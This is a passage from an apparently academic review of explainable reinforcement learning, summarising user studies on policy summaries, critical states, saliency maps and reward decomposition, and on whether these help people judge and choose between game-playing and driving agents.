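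Experiments should measure both RAIR and RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so measuring only RAIR would have made them look successful.

The method can also affect the behavior it measures. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which could have kept RAIR low in their study. The method is also hard to apply to an agent that plays a whole game, because a strategy is not a single answer that is either right or wrong. Researchers could pause the game, have participants choose a move and then show them the agent's choice, but they would need to know the right move in each state.

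### Taking over in particular states

An agent can be trustworthy in most states but fail in a few, so another approach is to test whether people take control at the right moments. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) reports such an experiment with 72 people in six groups. Participants saw an agent's *critical states*, in which, by the agent's own estimate, taking a particular action is very important. In the table-tennis video game Pong, for example, a critical state might be a moment when the paddle must move up immediately to hit the ball.

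For one group, the agent's critical states did not include states of this kind. The researchers predicted that these participants would later take control in similar states, but would leave the agent alone in other critical states, where they had seen it choose the right action.

Unlike an overall rating or a single choice between agents, this measure captures what Lee and See call specificity. But researchers have to know in advance which states the agent handles badly. If they also pick when people decide, as they did here, the results don't show whether anyone would notice such a state in time during a normal game. As with delegation, people who doubt their own skill may leave a weak agent in control.

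### Confidence and accuracy

Researchers can also ask people how sure they are of their answers and check whether the confident answers are more often right. This matters because a user who knows they don't understand an agent can look for more information or avoid using the agent.

Towers and colleagues had 100 people identify which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing and rate their confidence in each answer. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. When the explanation was a video of the agent in a similar situation, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. When the explanation was a sentence describing the agent's next action, people were confident or very confident in 220 of the 400 answers, but only about 28% of those 220 were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

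A result that close to guessing shows overconfidence on any reasonable reading of "confident". The 60% is harder to judge, because nobody has defined how often a "very confident" person should be right. Asking for percentages would solve this, because people who say they are 70% sure are calibrated if they are right about 70% of the time. Some categories also had very few answers. For the videos, people chose "very unconfident" only five times, and four of those answers were correct.

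People who rate their confidence are rating their own answers, so even perfectly calibrated confidence does not mean that their trust in the agent is calibrated. Someone can be rightly certain that an agent hunts ghosts without knowing how many points this earns.

### What researchers measure in practice

Many explanation methods for reinforcement learning agents are never tested with users. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers in the field, only 16 of which included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers add that researchers who do involve people tend to collect opinions, such as how understandable an explanation seems, and often declare success on that basis. They call for objective measures of what people can do with an explanation, and for every study to include a group without explanations as a baseline.

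The measures they list include predicting an agent's next action, identifying its goal and, for people who work alongside agents, the team's score. These are clearly better than opinions, but none involves choosing between agents or deciding whether to rely on one. Gyevnar and Towers also want researchers to measure "actionability", the ability of explanations to affect or change human behaviour. By that definition alone, explanation X in the invented example would do well because it changes many decisions, even though it doesn't improve them overall.

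Research on AI advice has moved further towards measuring reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty collected participants' own answers before showing them the advice, and ten used RAIR. Thirteen studies measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Most of this work uses tasks with a fixed correct answer and treats each decision as a one-off, so it shows little about whether people's reliance improves as they get to know a system.

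## Do summaries of behaviour help people pick the better agent?

The clips in a policy summary cover only a tiny part of what an agent does, so the choice of clips matters a great deal. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed showing the moments when the agent's choice of action makes the most difference. They compared this to the videos sports scouts make of a player's best scenes, except that their clips should also include failures. Later studies often use their method as a baseline.

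### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

HIGHLIGHTS measures the importance of a state by the gap between the agent's Q-values for the best and the worst action:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here are two states with invented Q-values:

| State | Left | Right | Up | Down | Best − worst | Best − second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ghosts nearby | 195 | 200 | 190 | 190 | 10 | 5 |
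| Ghost on the left | 20 | 200 | 190 | 185 | 180 | 10 |

When no ghosts are nearby, even the worst move lowers the agent's expected reward by only 10 points. The wrong move lowers it by 180 when a ghost is on the left, so the summary is much more likely to include that state.

To build the summary, a program runs the agent through 50 games and does the following at each step:

1. It calculates the importance of the current state.
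2. If the summary has fewer than five clips, it adds the state. Otherwise it adds the state only if it is more important than the least important one in the summary, which it then removes.
3. After adding a state, it ignores the next 50 steps so that clips don't overlap.
4. It stores the 29 steps before the chosen state and the 10 steps after it, because a single frame would mean little to a viewer.

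All five clips can show much the same thing, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the "diverse" version, therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old state if the new one is more important. A less important clip can then stay in the summary if it shows something different.

The table's last column instead measures importance by the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions, a measure Huber and colleagues switched to in 2021. Their Atari version of Ms. Pacman has nine actions, and some of them, such as "left" and "up-left", often do the same thing. Two of their three agents hardly used certain actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low, which made the lowest Q-value a poor basis for measuring importance.

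Best minus second-best picks out moments when only one move is good, while best minus worst picks out any moment when some move would be a disaster. The state with the ghost on the left scores only 10 on the new measure because the agent still has three safe moves. If ghosts also blocked the ways up and down, and those moves had Q-values of 20 as well, the state would score 180 on both measures.

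### Agents with different amounts of training

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with a simpler version of Ms. Pacman that has at most four moves. They trained a weak agent for 200 games, a medium one for 400 and a strong one for 2,000. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without the score, and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents.

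In the first experiment, 40 people compared all three pairs of agents with each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, randomly chosen clips, and the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with the first clips. For example, if people were right 60% of the time with random clips, they would be right about 78% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

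The first clips were particularly misleading when participants compared the weak agent with the strong one, which should have been the easiest pair to tell apart. Amir and Amir think this is because the strong agent took more risks early on. One participant expected its "risky turns" to end its game sooner. Watching an agent from the start until time runs out can therefore be worse than watching random moments.

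HIGHLIGHTS reliably beat random clips only when people compared the medium agent with the strong one. Amir and Amir argue that the weak and medium agents were too alike for any summary to help much, while random clips were enough to tell the weak agent from the strong one.

The second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the first clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time both versions of HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips on all three pairs. The odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with the basic version as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with DIV. DIV was significantly better than the basic version only when people compared the weak and medium agents, where the odds were 4.2 times as high. Participants often mentioned that DIV's clips showed the weak agent getting caught or the medium agent eating ghosts.

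The weak and medium agents were the hardest pair to compare in this study. They were only 470 points apart, compared with 1,094 for the medium and strong agents, and theirs is the high-difficulty comparison in the original paper. In their 2021 paper, Huber and colleagues identify the hardest pair correctly in a chart caption but mistakenly name the medium and strong agents in the text.

In the second experiment, people picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident in their choices. Amir and Amir suspect that people can't tell a good summary from a bad one because they don't know what a short summary leaves out.

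The results are good evidence that people can spot the more skilful agent from a few well-chosen clips. But these agents differed only in training, so participants could look for general signs of skill, such as eating ghosts, without having to work out what each agent was trying to do.

### What an agent fails to treat as important

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so if a poorly trained agent doesn't recognise a dangerous state, the summary could leave out the moments a user most needs to see. Amir and Amir considered this a limitation, but in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, also from 2018, Huang and colleagues treated such gaps as useful information. For example, a passenger has good reason not to get into a self-driving car whose list of critical states doesn't include red lights.

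They define a state as critical if the Q-value of the best action exceeds the average over all actions by more than some threshold $t$:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

$|A|$ is the number of actions. In the invented example above, the gap is about 51 with the ghost on the left and about 6 with no ghosts nearby. An alternative definition uses only the policy: a state is critical if the agent strongly prefers a few actions in it. Both definitions work best for agents whose training rewards them for acting randomly when the choice doesn't matter, since other agents may act as if every state were critical.

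The Pong experiment described earlier tested how people react to different flaws in a set of critical states. One of the six groups saw a set without errors, and another saw no states but read that the agent wins 95% of its games. The other four groups each saw a set with a single error: a missing critical state, a harmless state that the agent treated as critical (in a mild or a stronger version), or a wrong action.

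Only the wrong action clearly lowered people's trust ratings, and it also made them more willing to take control. A missing critical state did not lower the ratings. People who saw sets with missing or needless critical states took control somewhat more often, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11). Participants were evidently much better at noticing a wrong action than a missing critical state. Many were also cautious whatever they had seen. Almost half of the people who saw the flawless set still took control in a critical state, even though they had watched the agent handle a similar one correctly.

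Huang and colleagues had made up the critical states for Pong themselves. For their main experiment, they trained two agents to steer a car past slower traffic on a simulated highway. Agent A trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed once every 700 steps on average. Agent B trained for only 3,000 iterations and crashed once every 640 steps. It did almost as well overall but failed in a few simple situations that A could handle.

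Sixty people in three groups learned about both agents. One group saw ten critical states per agent, another saw a one-minute recording of each agent's driving, and the third saw randomly chosen states. Participants then rated their trust in each agent and how likely they would be to take control in particular situations.

People who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from agent B than from agent A (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference between the agents. The critical-states group also gave agent A higher trust ratings, but the difference was not significant.

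The contrast fits the earlier point that questionnaires are a poor guide to reliance, but it may simply be because the take-over test had more data. For each agent, participants answered the take-over question for seven critical situations but answered each trust question only once. Because the analysis pooled the seven situations, it shows that people relied less on the worse agent, but not that they knew where it would fail. Participants also only said how likely they were to take the wheel, and never did so.

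Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method puts a heavy burden on users, who must know the task well and infer from ten examples what else the agent treats as critical.

### Agents with different goals

In 2021 Huber and colleagues moved on to agents with different goals. They trained three neural networks to play the Atari version of Ms. Pacman. The regular agent learned from the game's score, the power-pill agent received rewards only for power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent learned from the score but also received a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

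The study had 133 participants in four groups. Two groups saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries, and two saw summaries of "likely" states, which a program picked at random from 10,000 recorded steps so that common situations came up more often. One group in each pair also saw saliency maps on top of the clips. Every summary had five clips, each showing a chosen state with the ten steps before and after it.

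Participants first described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects, such as power pills or blue ghosts, that they thought were most important to it. They gained points for relevant objects and lost points for irrelevant ones. Then they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play for them.

| What people saw | Correct choices between agents | Score for selecting objects |
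|---|---|---|
| Likely states | 54% | 1.50 |
| Likely states and saliency maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.50 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and saliency maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Without saliency maps, people made on average 2.1 correct choices out of three with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries and 1.63 with summaries of likely states, which show ordinary play (p = 0.014). Guessing would produce 1.5, so people learned almost nothing from clips of ordinary play about which agent was better. When both kinds of summary included saliency maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV led by 71% to 65%, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

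The summaries had a clearer effect on how well people understood the agents. Participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries did better at object selection, both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p = 0.00003). They were more likely to identify an agent's goal, as in one participant's comment, "Pacman wanted those ghosts!"

This test was harder than the one from 2018 because the agents differed in strategy as well as score. Even with the best summaries, people chose wrong about three times in ten. The test didn't measure whether people can match an agent to a task, because the bonus always went to those who picked the higher-scoring agent, and nobody had to choose one for survival or for eating power pills.

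### Saliency maps added little

Huber and colleagues made their saliency maps by tracing the Q-value of the agent's chosen action backwards through the neural network. At each layer, the method divides this value among the neurons that contributed to it, until it reaches the pixels. In the layers that process the image, their version mostly follows only the largest contributor, so the map marks just a few places. Participants saw these places in green.

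The maps did not significantly improve either choices or object selection. They came closest with likely states, where the share of correct choices rose from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). People who saw maps with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, averaging 2.13 against 1.50 (p = 0.088). They more often noticed that the agents mainly paid attention to the area around Ms. Pacman.

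Most participants did not mention the maps when they explained their answers. In the strategy task, fewer than one in three explanations mentioned the green areas, and even fewer did in the comparisons. Several people complained that the areas were hard to see or didn't help. A marking that moves around in a video is difficult to follow, and viewers who manage it still have to work out what it means for the agent's future moves.

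People can also draw the wrong conclusion. In pilot studies, some thought an agent was good because its attention was spread across the screen, which they took to mean it was considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned what was important. The maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights, as they should, but they barely depended on which action the agent was considering. They could therefore show roughly where an agent was looking but not why it chose one action over another.

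Among participants who completed the comparisons, the 17 who had taken an AI course or done AI research did better with the maps. Those shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with maps averaged 2.5 correct choices, compared with 1.6 for those shown HIGHLIGHTS-DIV without maps. This is only weak evidence because each group had just four or five such people, but it fits Huber and colleagues' suggestion that raw saliency maps may suit developers better than ordinary users.

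### Are decisive moments representative?

HIGHLIGHTS may mislead viewers because it deliberately shows unusual moments. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes may think the agent is reckless, even if it spends most of its time eating pills. Participants in the 2018 study sometimes based their choice on a single event, such as the weak agent getting caught once.

A study of the game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river, shows how much the choice of clips can matter. Sequeira and Gervasio, in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), showed 82 people clips of three agents, selected by 11 different rules. They then said where on the screen they thought each agent spent its time. The table shows how far their answers were from the truth for two of the agents, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). The cautious agent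 could see cars from farther away and spent longer on the road.

| Clips shown | Best-performing agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Best moments | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Worst moments | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Moments when the agent was unsure | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| One or more of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The choice of clips also changed how capable people thought the agents were, so the worry is justified. But clips of frequent situations are not a safe remedy, because they represented one agent well and the other poorly. A mixture of clips was never the most accurate option for these two agents, but it avoided the worst errors.

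Amir and Amir recognised the problem and proposed that summaries should tell users how likely each situation is, so that they don't give a single event too much or too little weight, but they didn't test this. Huber and colleagues found that representative clips left people close to guessing, so a summary can misrepresent how an agent spends its time and still help people choose.

That reply works when a few moments largely determine the outcome, as in a game where eating four ghosts scores as much as eating 300 pills. It is weaker when the outcome depends on many small decisions, because an agent can lose a little at every step without any single step counting as important. For instance, a passenger who wants a smooth ride cares about how a car brakes on an ordinary street, which a summary of near-collisions would probably not show.

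Summaries of decisive moments can also hide differences between agents. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) point out that two good agents may consider the same states important and act identically in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents behave very differently elsewhere.

### Written summaries and clips on request

Researchers have also looked for alternatives to a fixed set of clips, such as describing the agent's behaviour in words. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) converts everything an agent sees and does over 50 episodes into text, which a language model then summarises. A written summary can describe what usually happens, which five clips cannot. For an agent that had to unlock a door in a small grid world, the summary gave the usual episode length as 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average was 20.25.

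Participants preferred these summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and identified agents at least as well from them. The language model's summaries could still include made-up details, although they largely agreed with those of six experts. The method also needs a reliable way to put each state into words, which is much easier for a small grid than for a busy street.

Another approach is to let users decide what they want to see. With ASQ-IT, the system that Amitai and colleagues tested on simulated driving agents, users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between. The program translates the request into a formula and searches a library of recorded driving. A request for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, stays behind a car and ends in lane 4 becomes:

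$$(\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge X(\text{behind}\; U\; \text{lane 4})$$

In the formula, which users never see, $X$ means "from the next frame on" and $U$ means "until". The menus allowed 30,000 different requests. In a test, 40 people without training in logic correctly matched requests to clips or descriptions about 90% of the time on four of six questions.

Being able to request clips helped people in the study with 13 graduate students, who had to find the event that made an agent start crashing into other cars. Everyone made initial guesses based on two clips. Of the eight people who could then request clips, six revised their guesses, and four of those six got closer to the answer. The group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3. The other five people watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. Their average score fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and three of them abandoned the correct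 answer for a vaguer one. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because people could offer several guesses at first but only one at the end.

The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users had up to 40 clips each but no way to get the clip that would prove them wrong. One said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute". This weakness of fixed summaries would also affect someone choosing an agent. For example, a user who suspects that an agent is careful only when the road is empty needs to see it in traffic.

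However, the students were looking for a fault, and no one has shown that requesting clips helps people choose between working agents. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends both summaries and queries to teams of agents, but its two studies, with 20 and 21 participants, also tested understanding rather than choice between agents. The new summaries helped participants answer questions about how the agents coordinate.

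Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general impression of an agent, then request clips of whatever they want to examine more closely. They warn that requesting clips may be needless effort for someone who only wants a general idea. To choose between two agents, a user would have to make the same request for both, and some participants asked for a way to compare the results of two requests side by side.

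## Can people tell what an agent is pursuing from explanations of its decisions?

Knowing that a driving agent prioritises speed over staying in the right-hand lane helps a user decide whether to use it. With policy summaries, viewers have to infer such priorities from the agent's behaviour. Another approach explains individual decisions in terms of the rewards the agent expects from them.

### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

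A Q-value shows how much an agent prefers an action, but not why. An agent in a racing game might swerve to get closer to the finish or to avoid an obstacle, and the Q-value could be the same in both cases. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed splitting the reward function into named components. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each component, adds them up and picks the action with the highest total:

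$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q_c(s,a)$ is the future reward of type $c$ that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied this to four agents that drive on a simulated highway. The agents differed in what they received points for:

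| Agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Right-hand lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every agent also lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the run.

Suppose the Fast and Furious agent can either speed up or move one lane to the left, and has these (invented) Q-values:

| Action | Speed | Lane changes | Right-hand lane | Total |
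|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 40 | 12 | 3 | 55 |
| Move left | 30 | 20 | 1 | 51 |
| Difference | +10 | −8 | +2 | +4 |

The agent speeds up because 55 is more than 51. The totals alone show only a narrow preference, while the components show that the agent gives up 8 points from lane changes to gain 10 from speed. The right-hand lane component also favours speeding up, but a short explanation can leave it out because the gain from speed already outweighs the loss from lane changes. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this a minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. It saves the reader effort when there are many components.

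Users normally see the components as a bar chart. One chart is not enough to reveal an agent's priorities, because the heights of the bars depend on the situation. If a gap opened in the next lane, the lane-change bar might be the tallest even for the Fast and Furious agent.

### Why not tell people the rewards?

For the highway agents, a developer could show users the table of rewards. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that giving people direct information about the reward function worked well whether the function was simple or complex. People still had a higher workload and poorer understanding when the function had more features.

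However, an agent's rewards can be a poor guide to its priorities. One of the Ms. Pacman agents that Septon and colleagues trained concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, although it received only 1 point for each. It received 5 points for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a blue ghost, so someone who read the list of rewards would probably expect it to hunt ghosts.

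Developers can also be surprised by what their agent is pursuing. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land a small spacecraft and, to help it learn, gave it extra rewards during the descent, such as for slowing down. When they looked at the reward components, they found that these extra rewards governed almost all of the agent's decisions, even close to the ground, where they had expected avoiding a crash to matter most.

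### Can people read the bars?

Septon and colleagues tested reward decomposition with 127 people in the highway study and 159 in the Ms. Pacman study. Each study had four groups. Two saw states that HIGHLIGHTS chose, and two saw states drawn at random from the agent's play. In each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw a still image of each state with reward bars underneath.

For each pair of reward components, participants then said which one the agent prioritised, or that it was indifferent, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

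The bars helped in both studies. With HIGHLIGHTS states, for example, people who saw bars did better than people who watched videos, both on the highway (p = 0.018) and in Ms. Pacman (p < 0.001). Among people who watched videos, those shown HIGHLIGHTS states did better than those shown random states in Ms. Pacman (p = 0.002), but not on the highway. Among people who saw bars, the choice of states made no significant difference overall.

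It may have mattered when two priorities were close. The Fast and Furious agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people found it hard to judge:

| What people saw | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 41–69% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 34–54% |
| HIGHLIGHTS videos | 26% | 10–42% |
| Videos of random states | 18% | 3–33% |

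The bars clearly helped here, but the difference between 55% and 44% could be chance. Both video groups did worse than random guessing would, so the videos may have misled some people.

The pattern was different for the hardest Ms. Pacman agent, which valued blue ghosts only slightly more than ordinary pills. About 30% of people recognised this with HIGHLIGHTS, with or without bars. With random states, 20% recognised it with bars and 12% without. Perhaps too few of the random states showed a chance to eat a ghost.

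There are two reasons to be cautious about the benefit of the bars. Septon and colleagues worked out the Ms. Pacman agents' true priorities partly by looking at their Q-values, the same numbers the bars display. They concede that reward decomposition may have been "too suited" to the task. The groups with bars also saw still images instead of videos. Septon and colleagues chose stills because video may have made the saliency maps in the 2021 study hard to read, but the format could therefore account for part of the difference.

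Participants in Septon and colleagues' study judged one agent at a time and never chose between agents. Towers and colleagues later described the study as asking users to pick which of two agents they believed was better, which doesn't match Septon and colleagues' own account. The study is evidence that reward bars improve people's mental models, but it doesn't show whether reward bars would help people choose a more suitable agent.

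### Do the bars describe what the agent will do?

Septon and colleagues argue that reward bars are more faithful than saliency maps because the agent itself uses these values to choose its actions. This is true of the decision, but the bars can still be wrong about what happens next. Juozapaitis and colleagues had already warned about this problem with the training method that Septon and colleagues used, known as HRA. After each step, HRA moves each component's Q-value towards

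$$r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a')$$

The speed component is therefore calculated as if the agent will do whatever is best for speed from then on, and the lane-change component as if it will do whatever is best for changing lanes. The agent often can't do both. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead use the action $a^{+}$ that has the highest total:

$$r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}) \qquad\text{where}\qquad a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a')$$

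They proved that this rule leads each component to the correct value under standard conditions if the agent stores a separate value for every state and action.

In one test, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Moving up would have earned it the treasure but ended the game. Because HRA calculates each component separately, every other move appeared to leave time to collect both the treasure and some gold elsewhere. The bars for those moves included gold that the agent never went to get.

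Septon and colleagues checked that their highway agent earned about as much reward with HRA as without it. But Juozapaitis and colleagues note that the components can be wrong even when an agent performs well. Such errors may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the agent puts speed before lane changes, but they matter more to someone who reads the speed bar as a forecast, since the agent will probably collect less reward for speed than the bar shows.

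*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar error. An agent played a simple strategy game, and its reward bars showed large expected penalties for damaging its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. The agent had learned these values while it was still making random moves, some of which hit friendly units. After training it stopped making such moves, but the expected penalties remained. Only eight of the 124 participants, none of whom were AI experts, noticed the error, and all eight had seen reward bars.

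Participants saw reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. When they later described how the agent made decisions, only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither (p = 0.005). The extra information also had drawbacks, according to a longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020). People who saw bars found the task more mentally demanding than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007). At three of the 14 points where participants predicted the agent's next move, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best.

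### Showing what would have happened otherwise

Reward bars give numbers for the alternatives to an action but don't show what would have happened. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents these alternatives on video. Its program makes the agent take its second-best action and then follow its usual policy again. The video covers the next seven steps, showing the real car in green and the alternative as a red rectangle that moves away from it. The program selects the states in which the two cars' final positions differ most in the reward the agent expects from there on.

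The participants judged three agents with the same reward values as Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw all three kinds.

| What people saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary without explanations | 31% | not tested |
| Videos of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
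| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies (p < 0.001). Practice may have helped people in the second study, who always saw the combination last, but it can't explain the result of the first. Some of the improvement may also come from additional bars, because the combination showed bars for both actions, whereas people who saw only bars seem to have seen them just for the action the agent chose.

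Although the combination helped people most, 26 of the 49 participants in the second study ranked it last, and 28 ranked the videos first. One participant found the combination "too confusing". In the first study, the group with no explanations had the highest average satisfaction and the lowest accuracy, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

The videos are useful only if a single different action has a lasting effect. When Amitai and colleagues selected states by the gap between Q-values, as HIGHLIGHTS does, the agent usually returned to its original path straight away, and the two outcomes looked almost identical. They suggest that future work force a sequence of different actions.

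### Identifying one of four goals

Towers and colleagues asked a broader question than which of two rewards an agent prioritised. As described earlier, they trained four Ms. Pacman agents to eat ordinary pills, to eat power pills and blue ghosts, to survive, or to die as quickly as possible. Their 100 participants had to identify the agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation:

- a clip of what the agent did in a similar situation during its training
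- a chart and description of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map of what influenced that action

The reward forecasts build on a method from *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024). The method splits the Q-value by time instead of by type, so the agent predicts a separate reward for each coming step. A forecast for the agent that tries to survive should show half a point at every step the agent expects to stay alive.

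There were 400 answers for each kind of explanation, four per person. People who guessed would get 25% of answers right on average, and about five in 100 of them would get at least three of their four questions right.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least three of four correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 |
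| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

Only the clips helped people identify each of the four goals, and even they often misled people. They worked best for the agent that went after power pills and ghosts, which 69.3% of people identified correctly. For the agent that ate ordinary pills, more people chose power pills and ghosts (46) than the correct answer (41). An agent trying to eat every pill will also run over the power pills, so short clips of the two agents can look much the same.

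People shown the reward forecasts did better than guessing mainly because of one goal. They were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tries to die, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right about 30% of the time on average. To tell these apart, they had to remember how each reward function worked and match it to the size and timing of the expected rewards.

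People who read a description of the next action recognised the survivor 46.5% of the time, but they also chose "survive" in 36% of all their answers. Someone who chose "survive" that often while ignoring the descriptions would still be right about the survivor 36% of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe the agent was trying to survive or eat pills.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often mistook the agent that tries to die for one that eats ordinary pills. They evidently had ideas about which objects should matter for each goal, and these did not match what influenced the neural networks.

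### Confidence was a poor guide

The table shows how often people were right at each level of confidence, with the number of answers in brackets. It leaves out "very unconfident", which people chose only 5 to 16 times per explanation.

| Explanation | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 31.2% (32) | 48.9% (92) | 55.9% (213) | 60.3% (58) |
| Reward forecast | 30.6% (72) | 32.6% (132) | 36.9% (149) | 35.5% (31) |
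| Next action | 28.6% (42) | 28.7% (129) | 29.7% (172) | 20.8% (48) |
| Saliency map | 16.9% (83) | 25.2% (115) | 23.8% (143) | 24.4% (45) |

People's confidence predicted their accuracy only with the clips. When the explanation was the next action, accuracy was practically constant from "unconfident" to "confident" and dropped only for "very confident" answers. 10 of those answers (20.8%) were correct, and guessing would have produced 12. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy with this explanation fell as confidence rose, but it seems more accurate to say that the two were unrelated.

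People's ratings of the explanations were no more useful. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their understanding at 3.56 with the clips and 3.50 with the next-action descriptions, even though accuracy differed by 24 percentage points. The reward forecasts came second in accuracy but last in the ratings for both understanding and ease of use. A developer relying on these ratings would have ranked the forecasts below the saliency maps, which left people no more accurate than guessing.

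### Long-run aims and single moves

The two explanations about the agent's future did better than the two about its next action. This is to be expected, since agents with different goals often make the same move. Suppose that in some state, the agent that eats pills would go left 50% of the time and the survivor 40% of the time. Seeing the agent go left then multiplies the odds in favour of the pill-eater by only 1.25. Ten independent moves that each favour it by the same ratio would multiply the odds by about 9.

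Which of an agent's moves people see matters, as well as how many. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) describes a program that models how people infer a robot's objective from its behaviour, then selects the most informative examples to show them. In a driving study, some versions of this model helped people predict what the robot would do in new situations.

Research on explanations often tests whether people can predict an agent's next action. *ReShap* (2026), which presents policies in a form people can read, uses this test and a "trust calibration task" that asks people to rate their trust on a five-point scale. Someone could do well on both without knowing what the agent is trying to achieve.

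The Ms. Pacman results support explaining an agent's long-run aims less strongly than the ranking suggests. The clips were the only videos, and people may find it easier to learn from watching an agent than from text or a still image. The forecasts are a better test of whether information about the future helps, and most of their advantage came from a minus sign. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the selected clips were better than any other footage of the agent.

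In Septon and colleagues' study, people learned more about the agents' priorities from reward bars, which explained single decisions, than from videos. A local explanation can therefore reveal long-run aims if it covers future rewards. The bars also had labels such as "lane change", whereas the forecasts showed how much reward the agent expected and when, but not what it was for. This may be why the bars beat videos in one study while the forecasts did much worse than clips in the other. However, participants who saw the bars also had an easier task, because the questions were about the components the bars displayed.

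Developers can provide both kinds of information together. *TalkToAgent* (2025) splits Q-values by reward component and by time, and uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code so that it returns each component separately.

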